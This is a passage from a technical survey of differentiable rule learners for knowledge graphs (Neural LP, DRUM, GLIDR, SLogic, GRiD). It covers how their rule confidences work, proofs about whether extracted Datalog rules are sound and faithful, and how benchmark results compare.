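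Sadeghian and colleagues prove that a rank of r is enough to represent any r rules, with any confidences, without adding others. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Their experiments used a rank of 3 or 4, so a relation that needs a dozen unrelated rules would still get mixtures.

The weights come from L recurrent networks that process the steps in both directions. Sadeghian and colleagues chose this design because some relations can't follow others. For example, a father can't be someone's wife. All the target relations share the networks, so the networks have to learn each such restriction only once.

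DRUM also handles short rules differently, replacing Neural LP's stored results with an extra relation that links every entity to itself, so that a step can stay at the same entity. A one-condition rule can then fill two steps in two ways, by moving and then staying, or by staying and then moving. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) report in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* that the extraction procedure takes the larger of the two confidences, whereas the model adds them. If each is 0.25, the printed confidence is 0.25 but the rule contributes 0.5 to the score. Treating the printed rules as Datalog causes further errors. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the printed rules can misdescribe Neural LP, and Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM.

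Mixed rules evidently do more harm to the list of rules than to the ranking of answers. Sadeghian and colleagues compared DRUM at rank 1, which has the mixing flaw, with DRUM at rank 4. With up to two conditions per rule, MRR rose from 0.51 to 0.60 on Kinship, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 on Family and from 0.80 to 0.81 on UMLS, a dataset of medical concepts. Neural LP, which also has the flaw, scored 0.62 on Kinship. On WN18RR, DRUM had the same MRR as Neural LP, 0.435, when its rules could have two conditions, and reached 0.486 only when they could have three.

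### The rules in print

Yang and colleagues printed six of Neural LP's rules for FB15k-237:

```
partially_contains(x, z)
1.00   contains(y, x) ∧ contains(y, z)
0.45   contains(y, x) ∧ contains(z, y)
0.35   contains(x, y) ∧ contains(y, z)

marriage_location(x, z)
1.00   nationality(x, y) ∧ contains(y, z)
0.35   nationality(x, z)
0.24   place_lived(x, y) ∧ contains(y, z)
```

Yang and colleagues took these lists as a sign that the model had learned both the rules and how to distribute confidence among them, but they don't report how often any rule is right. The confidences of 1.00 don't show this either, because they divided every confidence by the highest one for the same relation. The top marriage rule, for example, predicts that an American married in every town in the United States. It may still be useful as a clue, since it narrows the candidates to places in one country.

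The single-product flaw shows up in the first list. All three rules combine "y contains x" or "x contains y" with "y contains z" or "z contains y". The fourth combination is missing:

```
contains(x, y) ∧ contains(z, y) → partially_contains(x, z)
```

Under the fourth rule, if x contains y and y is part of z, then x contains part of z. This is nearly the definition of the relation, at least if the arguments are in the order that makes sense of the marriage rules. But the confidence of every two-condition rule is a product, so this rule can only have 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.16. Under the top rule, Lyon would partially contain Paris because France contains both.

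The 0.35 for nationality on its own looks like another by-product. Yang and colleagues arranged the data so that no fact directly linked the two entities in a training question. The one-condition rule therefore couldn't have led to a right answer in training, and it probably gets its confidence from the two-condition rule above it.

Sadeghian and colleagues printed the top three rules of both systems for three relations in Family. Those for son were:

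```
Neural LP   son(y, z) ∧ brother(x, y)     → son(x, z)
            brother(x, z)                 → son(x, z)
            son(y, z) ∧ mother(y, x)      → son(x, z)

DRUM        nephew(x, y) ∧ brother(y, z)  → son(x, z)
            brother(x, y) ∧ mother(z, y)  → son(x, z)
            brother(x, y) ∧ daughter(y, z) → son(x, z)
```

(The original swaps x and z in the conclusions of DRUM's three rules, which would make parents the sons of their children.) The DRUM paper marks the last two Neural LP rules as wrong, along with two of Neural LP's three rules for wife, and states that DRUM's rules don't have this problem. Two computer science students who judged longer lists mostly agreed.

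These rules are wrong in different ways. Neural LP's third rule requires y to be both a son and a mother, so it can match nobody unless the data contain a mistake. It takes up weight and misleads a reader but doesn't change the predictions. The second rule does match people, and it raises the score of every brother. DRUM's first rule isn't quite right either. If Ben is Tom's nephew and Tom has two brothers, the rule implies that Ben is the son of both, though he may be the son of neither, since his parent could be Tom's sister.

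### What later systems mean by a weight

In Neural LP and DRUM, a rule's confidence is computed by multiplying shared weights. Later designers have tried to give this number a more definite meaning. *RNNLogic* (2020) trains a generator that proposes rules together with a predictor that reasons with them.

Johnson and colleagues argue that Neural LP and DRUM are hard to extract rules from because they count paths and mix them. In GLIDR, each rule has its own weights, and each set of weights fills one slot in that rule. To combine two conditions, the model takes the smaller of their values instead of multiplying them. Relations can still mix within a slot. One extracted rule for niece(x, y) requires y to be x's aunt or uncle and also to be somebody's brother, so the aunt option can never apply.

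*SLogic* (Le, Son and colleagues, 2025) drops the idea that a rule has one weight. Its program first finds rules, with up to five conditions on WN18RR and three on FB15k-237, by listing the paths that connect the two entities in known facts. It then counts how often each rule is right and scores the rule by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson score), so rules with little evidence rank lower. A rule that is right in 120 of 200 cases gets 0.53, while one that is right in 3 of 5 gets 0.23.

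Neural networks then score the rules again for each query. One network summarises the entity's surroundings in the knowledge base, another summarises the rule, and a third combines the two summaries into a score. Training teaches the networks to score rules that reach the right answer above plausible rules that reach a different one. A softmax turns the scores of the best candidates into weights. Each extra path adds less than the one before. One path contributes 0.46 of a rule's weight, two together contribute 0.76, and ten contribute nearly all of it.

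Le and colleagues give an example of two rules for isLocatedIn, one that goes through an event and one that goes through a capital city. The capital rule has the higher Wilson score, 0.96 against 0.85. SLogic also scores the capital rule higher for the University of Alaska System, 0.02 against −1.64, but it scores the event rule higher for the film *Old Shatterhand*, −0.35 against −2.48. If these were the only two candidates, the event rule would have under 4% of the weight for the university and almost 99% for the film.

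A single list of confidences cannot describe a model like this. Each answer comes with readable rules and their weights, but the reasons for the weights are inside the networks. This weighting improves the results considerably: SLogic's MRR was 32% higher on WN18RR and 18% higher on FB15k-237 than that of a fixed version in which Le and colleagues ranked the same rules by Wilson score alone.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models*, instead took the weights out of the network altogether. Their system, GRiD, generates rules whose conditions can branch or form loops. It represents the conditions as a small table with up to six variables, where each entry names the relation between two of them or is empty. GRiD uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. In training, it randomly replaces entries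 in known tables, more at each step, and a network learns to restore the originals. To produce a new rule for a given relation, the network starts from a random table and removes the noise step by step.

A second round of training rewards the network for good rules. The reward is the geometric mean of three measures: the share of known facts that a rule accounts for, its standard confidence, and its confidence by AMIE's measure. A rule therefore has to do reasonably well on all three. GRiD computes each rule's weight from the same measures, so the weight is a property of the data. The network only proposes rules and takes no part in prediction, so the explicit rules are the model and don't have to be extracted.

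Being explicit doesn't make them true. These are two of the branching rules that Cheng and colleagues print for YAGO3-10, a large dataset drawn partly from Wikipedia:

```
isMarriedTo(x, y) ∧ isCitizenOf(y, w) ∧ DealsWith(y, z) → isCitizenOf(x, z)

exports(x, y) ∧ imports(z, y) ∧ hasCurrency(x, w) ∧ hasCurrency(z, w) → isLocatedIn(x, z)
```

The first rule requires y to be a person's spouse and also, it seems, a country with trading partners, which suggests a misprint. France and Germany both use the euro, so the second rule would place France in Germany if France exports something that Germany imports.

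### Benchmark results

SLogic and GRiD have higher scores than Neural LP and DRUM in their own designers' tables. The figures below are MRRs.

| Reported by | System | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Neural LP | 0.38 | 0.24 | – |
| | DRUM | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
| | SLogic | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Neural LP | 0.38 | 0.24 | – |
| | DRUM | 0.37 | 0.23 | – |
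| | AnyBURL | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| | GRiD | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

SLogic and GRiD can't be compared from this table. Cheng and colleagues tested GRiD on a random split of each dataset, with nine parts for training and one for testing, while Le and colleagues tested SLogic on the standard split. They also handled ties differently. Rule learners often give many entities the same score, and if no rule applies, every entity scores zero. Cheng and colleagues counted only the entities with strictly higher scores, so the right answer ranks first even when every entity scores zero. Le and colleagues gave it the average rank of the tied entities. This choice can affect the results more than the model does. When Le and colleagues re-tested another neural rule learner, NCRL, with average ranks, its MRR on WN18RR was 0.27 instead of the published 0.67.

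DRUM's ranking is uncertain too. The figures Le and colleagues give for it come from earlier papers and are far below the 0.486 on WN18RR and 0.343 on FB15k-237 that Sadeghian and colleagues reported. By Sadeghian and colleagues' figures, SLogic matches DRUM on WN18RR and trails it on FB15k-237. Neural LP's results vary just as much. Johnson and colleagues list a Hits@1 of 16.7% on Kinship, taken from the RNNLogic paper, whereas Sadeghian and colleagues measured 46% to 48%.

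Some published results can't be right. MRR can never be lower than Hits@1, because every first place counts as 1 in the average. Yet Cheng and colleagues give DRUM an MRR of 36.7% and a Hits@1 of 38.4% on WN18RR, and Johnson and colleagues give GLIDR an MRR of 0.72 and a Hits@1 of 73.5% on Kinship.

Comparing the new designs with plain rule mining is a fairer test of whether they help. On FB15k-237, AnyBURL's MRR comes within about 0.01 of GRiD's in Cheng and colleagues' own table. On WN18RR, AnyBURL's full rule set had an MRR of 0.496 in tests by Eiter, Soldà and Xia, about the same as SLogic. Branching rules also explain little of GRiD's lead over Neural LP on FB15k-237, where GRiD had an MRR of 0.418 with chain rules alone and averaged 0.423 with both kinds. They made a larger difference on WN18RR, where adding them while keeping the total number of rules constant raised MRR from 0.387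 to 0.451.

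## What has been proved about extracted rules

The arithmetic in Neural LP and DRUM is simple enough that researchers can prove general facts about the rules extracted from them. Tena Cucala and colleagues did this for Neural LP in 2022, and Wang and colleagues extended the results to DRUM in 2024. A high enough extraction threshold, γ, guarantees that the extracted rules derive only facts that the model predicts. No threshold guarantees that they derive all of those facts, and for some models no set of Datalog rules can match the predictions exactly, because these networks count paths and Datalog doesn't. Each available repair makes the rules harder to extract, limits them to one dataset or makes the model less expressive.

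### Soundness and completeness as containment

Let D be any finite set of facts. Write M(D) for the facts that a model M predicts from D, and R(D) for the facts that a set of rules R derives from D. With ⊆ for "is part of", soundness, completeness and faithfulness can be written as:

```
R is sound for M       if   R(D) ⊆ M(D)   for every D
R is complete for M    if   M(D) ⊆ R(D)   for every D
R is faithful to M     if   R(D) = M(D)   for every D
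```

D can mention any entities, including ones that never appeared in training, but only relations for which the model has weights.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty set of rules is sound for every model because it derives nothing. A set of rules that concludes, without any conditions, that every relation holds between every two entities is complete for every model.

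R(D) covers only one round of rule application, whereas a Datalog program normally keeps applying its rules to its own conclusions until it derives no new facts. For example, if the rule is brother(x, y) ∧ brother(y, z) → brother(x, z) and the facts link each of five brothers only to the next, one round links the men who are two places apart, and a second round links the rest. So faithful rules run as an ordinary Datalog program may produce more facts than the model predicts in a single pass. The two would agree if the model also ran repeatedly, with its predictions added to D each time.

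The model predicts a fact if its score is strictly above β, and the extraction procedure writes out a rule if its confidence is strictly above γ.

### Scores are weighted counts

All the proofs depend on one formula. For a possible fact h(s, t), such as uncle(carl, dina), the score is

```
sum over rules r of   w(r) × n(r)
```

The sum runs over every chain rule that concludes h, up to the model's maximum length. The weight w(r) depends only on the model's parameters. The count n(r) is the number of ways to match the rule's antecedent to the facts with s at one end and t at the other. This count is at most one for a rule with one condition, but it can be larger for longer rules because they can match through many intermediate entities.

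Wang and colleagues prove this as a lemma for DRUM, and Tena Cucala and colleagues prove the equivalent for Neural LP. The proof multiplies out the brackets, which gives each sequence of relations its own term, a product of weights times a product of matrices. The entry for s and t in the matrix product is the number of paths that follow the sequence. Several terms can stand for the same rule, as when DRUM fills a spare step by staying at an entity. These terms have the same path count, so their weights add up to a single weight, w(r).

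Database theorists describe the difference from Datalog as one between set semantics and bag semantics. Under set semantics, a result is either present or absent, while under bag semantics, a result obtained in three ways appears three times. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) links bag semantics to ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers, which these networks perform before applying their weights.

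Wang and colleagues give a medical example. A DRUM model puts all its weight on one rule, and β is 1.5:

```
contact(x, y) ∧ diagnose(y, z) → diagnose(x, z)
```

The rule has a weight of 1, so the score of diagnose(alice, flu) is the number of flu patients Alice has been in contact with. The model predicts flu after contact with two patients but not after contact with one. The rule contains the right relations but not the number of contacts required, so a doctor who read it in the usual way would expect one contact to be enough.

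### A threshold that guarantees soundness

The extracted rules are sound if γ is at least β. To see why, suppose an extracted rule derives a fact from a set of facts D.

1. The procedure wrote the rule out, so its printed confidence is above γ and therefore above β.
2. The rule's weight w(r) is at least as large as its printed confidence. DRUM's extraction procedure, for example, prints the largest of several terms that add up to w(r).
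3. The antecedent matches D at least once, so the rule adds at least w(r) to the fact's score.
4. No other rule can lower the score, because all the weights are zero or positive.

The score is therefore above β, and the model predicts the fact too.

The guarantee no longer holds when γ is below β. Tena Cucala and colleagues show this with a model whose only rule has one condition and a weight of 0.5, with β also set to 0.5. When the condition holds, the score is 0.5, which isn't above β, so the model predicts nothing. With any γ below 0.5, the list includes the rule, which then derives a fact that the model doesn't predict. A γ below β does no harm if no rule has a confidence between the two, but there is no general reason to expect that.

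The worked example for uncle shows why γ is hard to choose. Carl scored 0.46, with 0.36 from the mother's-brother rule and 0.10 from the niece rule, and no rule had a confidence above 0.36. Suppose β is 0.45, so that the model predicts uncle(carl, dina). If γ is also 0.45, the list of extracted rules is empty, which is sound but leaves the prediction unexplained. Lowering γ to 0.3 adds the mother's-brother rule, which is unsound because it still derives uncle(carl, dina) after the niece fact is deleted, when Carl's score falls to 0.36 and the model no longer predicts it. Every γ either leaves the prediction unexplained or admits this unsound rule.

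A better extraction procedure could deal with this case by joining the two antecedents:

```
brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) ∧ niece(z, x) → uncle(x, z)
```

This rule is ordinary Datalog, though no longer a chain rule, and it is sound for the model because the two weights sum to 0.46. Datalog can therefore express a prediction that depends on several different rules at once, but not one that depends on the same rule matching several times.

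### Why some models have no faithful Datalog rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove this with a model that has one rule with two conditions, a weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.75. They use abstract symbols, but the rule could be that people know the friends of their friends:

```
friend(x, y) ∧ friend(y, z) → knows(x, z)
```

Compare two sets of facts:

```
D₁   friend(amy, bob), friend(bob, dan)
     one path from Amy to Dan, score 0.5, no prediction

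D₂   the same facts plus friend(amy, cal), friend(cal, dan)
     two paths from Amy to Dan, score 1, prediction knows(amy, dan)
```

Now suppose some Datalog program R is faithful to this model. R can mention only finitely many people by name, so we can assume it doesn't mention Cal. Since R is complete, it derives knows(amy, dan) from D₂.

Replacing Cal's name with Bob's throughout D₂ turns the two facts about Cal into the two facts about Bob, which leaves D₁. Any Datalog derivation from D₂ still works after this change, because a condition that matched a fact about Cal now matches the same fact about Bob, and Datalog doesn't require different variables to stand for different people. So R also derives knows(amy, dan) from D₁. The model doesn't predict that fact from D₁, so R isn't sound, contrary to the assumption. Logicians call this property preservation under homomorphisms, and *A note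 on monadic datalog on unranked trees* (2013) describes it as well known.

The argument holds however R was obtained and whatever the length or shape of its rules, so longer rules, branching rules or a better extraction algorithm would not get around it. No list of rules for this model can be both sound and complete, although one can write a sound list by leaving the friend rule out or a complete list by including it.

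The theorem proves only that at least one such model exists, and that model's weights were set by hand. But a similar argument covers almost any Neural LP model that training could produce. The softmax makes every confidence positive, and those for one conclusion add up to 1. With 224,676 possible two-condition rules on FB15k-237, some must have confidences below 0.000005, far lower than any useful β. One match of such a rule doesn't produce a prediction, but enough matches do. Giving all the intermediate entities the same name then leads to the same contradiction.

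The practical effect is less clear. If a rule has a weight of 0.000001 and β is 0.001, the rule needs more than a thousand intermediate entities between the same two endpoints to produce a prediction by itself. Few real knowledge bases contain close to that many for most pairs of relations. Rules with weights just under β are more serious, because two matches are enough to produce a prediction.

### Rules that count

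Datalog can count to a fixed number if its rules may also require two variables to stand for different entities. The medical model then has an exact description:

```
contact(x, y₁) ∧ diagnose(y₁, z) ∧ contact(x, y₂) ∧ diagnose(y₂, z) ∧ y₁ ≠ y₂ → diagnose(x, z)
```

Without the inequality, y₁ and y₂ could both be Bob, and the rule would fire after a single contact. The renaming argument doesn't work for a rule with this inequality, because merging two patients into one violates it. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) also uses inequalities, to give rules for graph neural networks a limited ability to count. A rule that needs five matches contains five copies of its antecedent and an inequality for each pair of copies. If the chain has several intermediate entities, any two copies must differ in at least one of them.

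The inequality also treats different names as different things. Suppose a knowledge base lists Dina's mother twice, once as Ann and once as Ann Lee, with the same facts under both names. The mother's-brother rule then matches twice, and Carl's score from that rule rises from 0.36 to 0.72. The duplicate entry alone takes him past a β of 0.45. A counting rule describes this behaviour correctly, but an ordinary reading of the rule would not reveal it.

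Wang and colleagues prove that every DRUM model has a faithful set of counting rules, and they give an algorithm that finds it. A chain can have any number of matches in the data, but the rules only need to count them until their combined weight exceeds β. For a chain r with weight w(r), this takes β/w(r), rounded down, plus 1 matches. With a weight of 0.36 and a β of 0.45, it takes 2. The algorithm goes through every combination of counts up to these limits, adds up the weights, and writes a rule for each combination whose total is above β.

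In the uncle example, this method checks 72 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), because each of the two rules with two conditions can match zero, one or two times, and each of the three rules with one condition can match or not. Of these, 59 have a total above 0.45, but most only add unnecessary conditions to a smaller combination, so nine rules are enough. One is the joined rule with the mother and the niece. Another requires Carl to be the brother of two different mothers of Dina.

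That is for only five chains with nonzero weight. The Family dataset has 12 relations, or 24 with their reversed versions, which gives 24 chains with one condition and 576 with two. Even if each of these 600 chains could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits. Wang and colleagues accept that their algorithm for extracting an exact set of rules is impractical, and they didn't run it on their benchmarks. They also concede that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

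### Rules for one dataset

A method that needs less computation keeps soundness on all data but aims for completeness on only one chosen set of facts. For each fact that the model predicts from this set, the method finds every path between the fact's two entities, up to the model's maximum length. It then writes a counting rule whose conditions describe all of these paths, and this rule derives the predicted fact. If the only paths from Carl to Dina are the one through Dina's mother and the niece fact, the result is the joined uncle rule.

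This is a reasonable choice for a knowledge base that seldom changes. Wang and colleagues extracted such rules for all their benchmarks in less than three minutes each. The slowest was NELL-995 v1, which took nearly 170 seconds with γ at 0.01 because a few of its entities have very many links, creating up to 1.5 million paths.

The weakness is that the conditions include every path, whatever its weight. If the knowledge base also recorded that Carl was Dina's neighbour, neighbour(x, z) would become a condition of the rule, even if the model gave it a weight close to zero. The longer rule would still be sound, but a reader couldn't tell from it which conditions the prediction needed. And when new facts are added, the model may make predictions that none of the existing rules derive.

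### Replacing sums with maxima

The remaining repairs change the model. Neural LP sums over intermediate entities when it multiplies matrices, and over relations and stored results when it blends them. Tena Cucala and colleagues propose max-Neural-LP, which replaces each of these sums with a maximum. When it multiplies matrices A and B, the entry for (x, z) is the largest product A(x, y) × B(y, z) over all y, instead of the sum of these products. If three intermediate people each give a product of 1, the entry is 1 instead of 3.

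All the sums have to go, since sums and maxima can't trade places. The largest of 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 is 1, for instance, but the largest of 1 and 0 plus the largest of 0 and 1 is 2. Once no sums remain, the score of a fact is simply

```
the largest w(r) among the rules r that match at least once
```

where w(r) is now the largest of the terms for the rule instead of their total. From here the proof of faithfulness is short. Set γ equal to β. The model predicts a fact exactly when some matching rule has a weight above β, and the extraction procedure writes out exactly the rules with weights above β. So the model predicts a fact if and only if a rule on the list derives it. The original extraction algorithm works without any changes.

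With the weights from the uncle example, Carl would score 0.36, because his two sources of support are no longer added together. The model would make no predictions at a β of 0.45, and the mother's-brother rule would describe it perfectly at a β of 0.3. Each score equals the confidence of one printed rule, so the confidences determine both which facts the model predicts and how it ranks them, which is more than faithfulness requires.

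Faithful lists can be long, however. For max-Neural-LP, the β that gave Tena Cucala and colleagues the best F1 on validation data was typically around 0.00001. At that β, a faithful list has to include every rule with a confidence above 0.00001.

Wang and colleagues made two similar changes to DRUM, which adds up several products of weighted relations. Their SMDRUM model takes maxima inside each product but still adds the products together. At rank 3, up to three chains can jointly support a conclusion, and each contributes only once. This allows rules like the following, which explains a diagnosis by a symptom together with a contact:

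```
hasSymptom(x, u) ∧ indicativeOf(u, z) ∧ contact(x, y) ∧ diagnose(y, z) → diagnose(x, z)
```

Suppose Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The rule derives flu for her but not tuberculosis. A list with only the symptom condition would derive both.

SMDRUM always has a faithful set of Datalog rules, but finding it requires trying every combination of one chain from each product. With a rank of 3 and rules of up to three conditions, FB15k-237 v1, which has 180 relations, gives about 47 million sequences per product and about 10²³ combinations. Wang and colleagues report that extraction hadn't finished after three hours. The SMDRUM rules they publish come from a restricted search that ran for a fixed time and ignored products with small contributions, so those rules aren't guaranteed to be complete.

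Their other model, MMDRUM, also takes the maximum over the products, so every prediction depends on a single chain, as in max-Neural-LP. The extraction procedure builds a rule one condition at a time and abandons it once its confidence falls to γ or below, because multiplying by further weights between 0 and 1 can't raise the confidence. Extraction took less than ten seconds for each of the 12 datasets in their timing comparison, even with γ at 0.01.

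| Model | What adds up | Rules that can be faithful | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | every match of every chain | Datalog with inequalities | impractical |
| SMDRUM | the best chain from each product | Datalog rules that join several chains | unfinished after three hours in one test |
| MMDRUM | nothing; the best chain decides | chain rules | seconds |

The price of MMDRUM is that it can't require two chains at once. Wang and colleagues give this rule as an example of what it can't express:

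```
bornIn(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, y) → citizenOf(x, y)
```

Suppose a model whose rules have at most two conditions predicts French citizenship for someone about whom the knowledge base records only that she was born in France and lives there. The score is the larger of two weights, one for bornIn and one for livesIn. The larger weight is above β by itself, so the model also predicts citizenship either for everyone born in France or for everyone who lives there. Chains with three conditions don't solve the problem. They can lead from a person to a country, back to a resident and on to a country again, but nothing requires that resident to be the original person.

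Neither MMDRUM nor max-Neural-LP can express a rule that requires contact with two flu patients. This may matter little for family relations, where one mother is enough to support a conclusion. It matters more where repeated evidence is stronger, as with infections, because a doctor might reasonably want to distinguish one contact from two.

A model that avoids counting paths can still yield unfaithful rules. GLIDR keeps its values between 0 and 1, which prevents counting when each of its slots holds one relation. When a slot blends several, extracting a rule requires choosing which relations to write down, and Johnson and colleagues found that none of their methods for choosing worked best for all rules. Even with exact one-hot weights, GLIDR can give a different answer from its extracted rule if the rule's conditions form a loop, because the network checks each condition separately and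 keeps the entities that pass. Suppose a rule requires three people in a ring, each a friend of the next, and the data contain only a ring of six. Everyone has a friend and is a friend of someone, so the network treats the rule as satisfied, although no three people form a ring. Johnson and colleagues point out that the check is exact for chains and for branching rules without loops.

### What the guarantees cover

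The soundness proof assumes that weights are never negative, which softmax ensures in Neural LP and DRUM. In a network where a fact can lower a score, a rule with a high weight could match while something else in the data cancelled the prediction. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports some trained models with other architectures for which no Datalog rule is sound.

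The version of Neural LP that Tena Cucala and colleagues analyse also leaves out the optional rescaling of stored vectors. With rescaling, the score could be below β even when a rule with a weight above β matches, so the soundness theorem doesn't carry over to a model that uses rescaling.

The negative results are weaker than they may sound, because the definitions cover every possible set of facts. A list of rules is unfaithful if its results differ from the model's on a single contrived set, even if they match on every knowledge base anyone has compiled.

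The theorems are about whether the extracted rules match the model, not whether the rules are true in the real world. For instance, the max models can still mix the conditions of different rules. In the nephew example, the two correct rules and the two mixtures all had a confidence of 0.25, and taking maxima doesn't change that. If β is 0.2, the faithful list for such a model contains all four rules, including the two false mixtures.

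The rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from MMDRUM on Family include examples of their own:

```
0.999   brother(x, y) ∧ brother(y, z) → brother(x, z)
0.985   brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, u) ∧ mother(u, z) → uncle(x, z)
```

The brother rule, which looks like a definition, can make a man his own brother. If Carl and Ben are brothers, x and z can both be Carl. The uncle rule describes a great-uncle. Wang and colleagues judge most of the rules they print from the other benchmarks to be correct and understandable, though one of those rules appears to imply that anyone who won an award for a film also produced it.

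These flaws come from the model, not the extraction. If β is lower than the confidences shown, the soundness theorem guarantees that the model predicts brother(carl, carl) when the data list the two men as each other's brothers. Deleting the rule would make the list look better but describe the model less accurately.

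## How much of a trained model's behaviour the extracted rules reproduce

How well extracted rules agree with a model on real data has to be measured, and so far the agreement has been poor. On most benchmarks, the rules extracted from Neural LP and DRUM derive a small share of the facts that the models predict.

### Counting the predictions that the rules explain

Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP, with rules of up to three conditions, on all four versions of FB15k-237, NELL-995 and WN18RR. They then applied the model and its extracted rules separately to the same incomplete set of test facts. They set γ equal to β, which gives the longest list of rules that the soundness theorem covers. The model therefore predicts every fact that the rules derive, so the number of derived facts divided by the number of predicted facts is the share of predictions that the rules account for.

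On FB15k-237 and NELL-995 this share was often under 3%, and on WN18RR it was typically between 5% and 30%. It was generally higher at lower thresholds, but even at the lowest (β = 0.001) it ranged from about 1% to 54% across the 12 datasets. At the highest (β = 0.5) it was zero on all of them. These thresholds are plausible choices, since the β with the best F1 on validation data was between 0.001 and 1 for most of the benchmarks.

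Coverage is low because the extraction procedure filters each rule by its own confidence, while the model adds up the contributions of all the rules and paths that lead to an answer. In Neural LP, the confidence of a three-condition rule is the product of seven weights, three that select relations and four that select stored results. If each weight is 0.5, the confidence is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, and with β and γ at 0.02 the procedure leaves the rule out. But if five such rules lead to the same answer, or one such rule reaches it through five different intermediate entities, the answer scores 0.04 and the model predicts it, even though the extracted list contains no rule that explains the prediction.

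The measure counts correct and incorrect predictions alike. A model with a low β predicts many facts, and the unexplained ones could include most of its mistakes. Tena Cucala and colleagues don't report coverage of correct predictions separately. A figure of 3% therefore means that the rules leave most of the model's predictions unexplained, but not necessarily most of its correct ones.

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DRUM, with three products and rules of up to two conditions. They used the same 12 datasets and four values of β from 0.0001 to 0.1. The rules covered less than 7% of the predictions in all 48 cases, and none in five of them.

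The DRUM figures call for some caution, however. Half of the 48 figures lie between 5.5% and the maximum of 6.25%, which is exactly one sixteenth, although the datasets are very different and β varies by a factor of a thousand. Long products can't be the whole explanation, because each product here has only two weights. On WN18RR v1, a step can follow any of nine relations forwards or backwards, or stay where it is, which makes 361 possible two-step sequences. Their weights add up to 3, so the average is about 0.008, or 80 times the lowest β. Training may push most of these weights close to zero, but such a uniform ceiling looks more like an effect of the calculation than a property of 12 separate models. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the ceiling.

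### What exact rules cost in accuracy

The variants that replace sums with maxima have faithful rules, so coverage is complete. The question is how much worse they predict.

Using maxima does not seem to reduce Neural LP's accuracy at all. In tests by Tena Cucala and colleagues, max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 than the original on 11 of the 12 datasets, though by a point or less on five of those. The largest gain was on NELL-995 v4, from 12.3% to 60.7%. That gain probably has more to do with the low baseline than with maxima, because Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 69.0% for ordinary Neural LP on the same dataset with shorter rules. Neither version got above 17% on WN18RR, so the comparison there means little.

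DRUM is a better predictor to begin with, so its accuracy can fall further. The table shows results for the three datasets with the most instructive differences. In the MMDRUM variant, a single chain decides each prediction, while SMDRUM still adds up the best chain from each product.

| Dataset | F1: DRUM | F1: SMDRUM | F1: MMDRUM | Precision and recall: DRUM | Precision and recall: MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
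| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 97.0, 82.9 | 93.3, 92.9 |
| WN18RR v2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 100, 60.8 | 57.3, 67.1 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 | 97.4, 76.0 | 100, 19.0 |

DRUM and MMDRUM were within two points of each other on FB15k-237 and the other three versions of NELL-995. MMDRUM was 6 to 14 points worse than DRUM on all four versions of WN18RR.

The two large losses have opposite causes. On WN18RR v2, MMDRUM found slightly more of the missing facts than DRUM, but 43% of its predictions were wrong, whereas none of DRUM's were. We would expect this if DRUM predicted a fact only when several paths supported it, which MMDRUM can't require. On NELL-995 v1, MMDRUM made no wrong predictions but found only 19% of the missing facts. SMDRUM found 70% of them, so letting a few chains jointly support a prediction recovered most of the loss.

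F1 also depends on the threshold β chosen on the validation data, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance over many thresholds. By that measure, MMDRUM's advantage on Family disappears (94.4% against 94.3%) and its deficit on NELL-995 v1 shrinks from 53.5 points to 17.5. Much of the F1 difference on these two datasets therefore comes from the choice of threshold. On WN18RR v2 the deficit stays at 13 points, which is the clearest evidence that restricting a model to exact chain rules can reduce its predictive ability.

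### When several weights become one relation

Neural LP's extraction procedure lists every combination of relations as a separate rule. Other procedures write down only one relation for each condition, so they reduce a weighted mixture of relations to a single name.

Suppose a model has learned to predict uncles with a rule of two conditions. In the first condition it puts 0.7 of its weight on brother and 0.3 on sister, and in the second it puts all its weight on mother. Dina's mother Ann has a brother, Carl, and a sister, Beth. The model gives uncle(carl, dina) a score of 0.7 and uncle(beth, dina) a score of 0.3. Writing down the relation with the largest weight gives the familiar rule:

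```
brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → uncle(x, z)
```

With β at 0.5, this rule describes what the model does with these facts. With β at 0.2, the model also labels Beth an uncle, which doesn't follow from the rule. Changing the first condition to "brother or sister" would make the rule right for 0.2 but wrong for 0.5. The right wording depends on β, which isn't one of the weights the procedure reads.

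A ranking test would not reveal the problem. For the query uncle(?, dina), the model ranks Carl first and gets a perfect score. If Dina had aunts but no uncles, the model would rank an aunt first. The test would never include that query, because test queries are made from true facts.

A second mixture makes matters worse. If the model also splits the second condition, with 0.7 on mother and 0.3 on father, the four combinations get these scores:

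```
                  mother (0.7)    father (0.3)
brother (0.7)         0.49            0.21
sister  (0.3)         0.21            0.09
```

With β at 0.2, the model counts a mother's sister as an uncle, but not a father's sister. A father's brother and a mother's sister have the same score, so the model accepts both or neither, whatever the value of β. Someone who read the weights as "mostly brother, mostly mother" probably wouldn't guess either fact.

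### GLIDR before and after extraction

Johnson and colleagues tested the rule learner GLIDR both before and after this rounding, so their results show its effect in practice. They train the model in a soft mode, where every slot in a rule holds a blend of relations. Extraction converts it to a hard mode, where all the weights are 0 or 1 and the network therefore encodes a definite rule.

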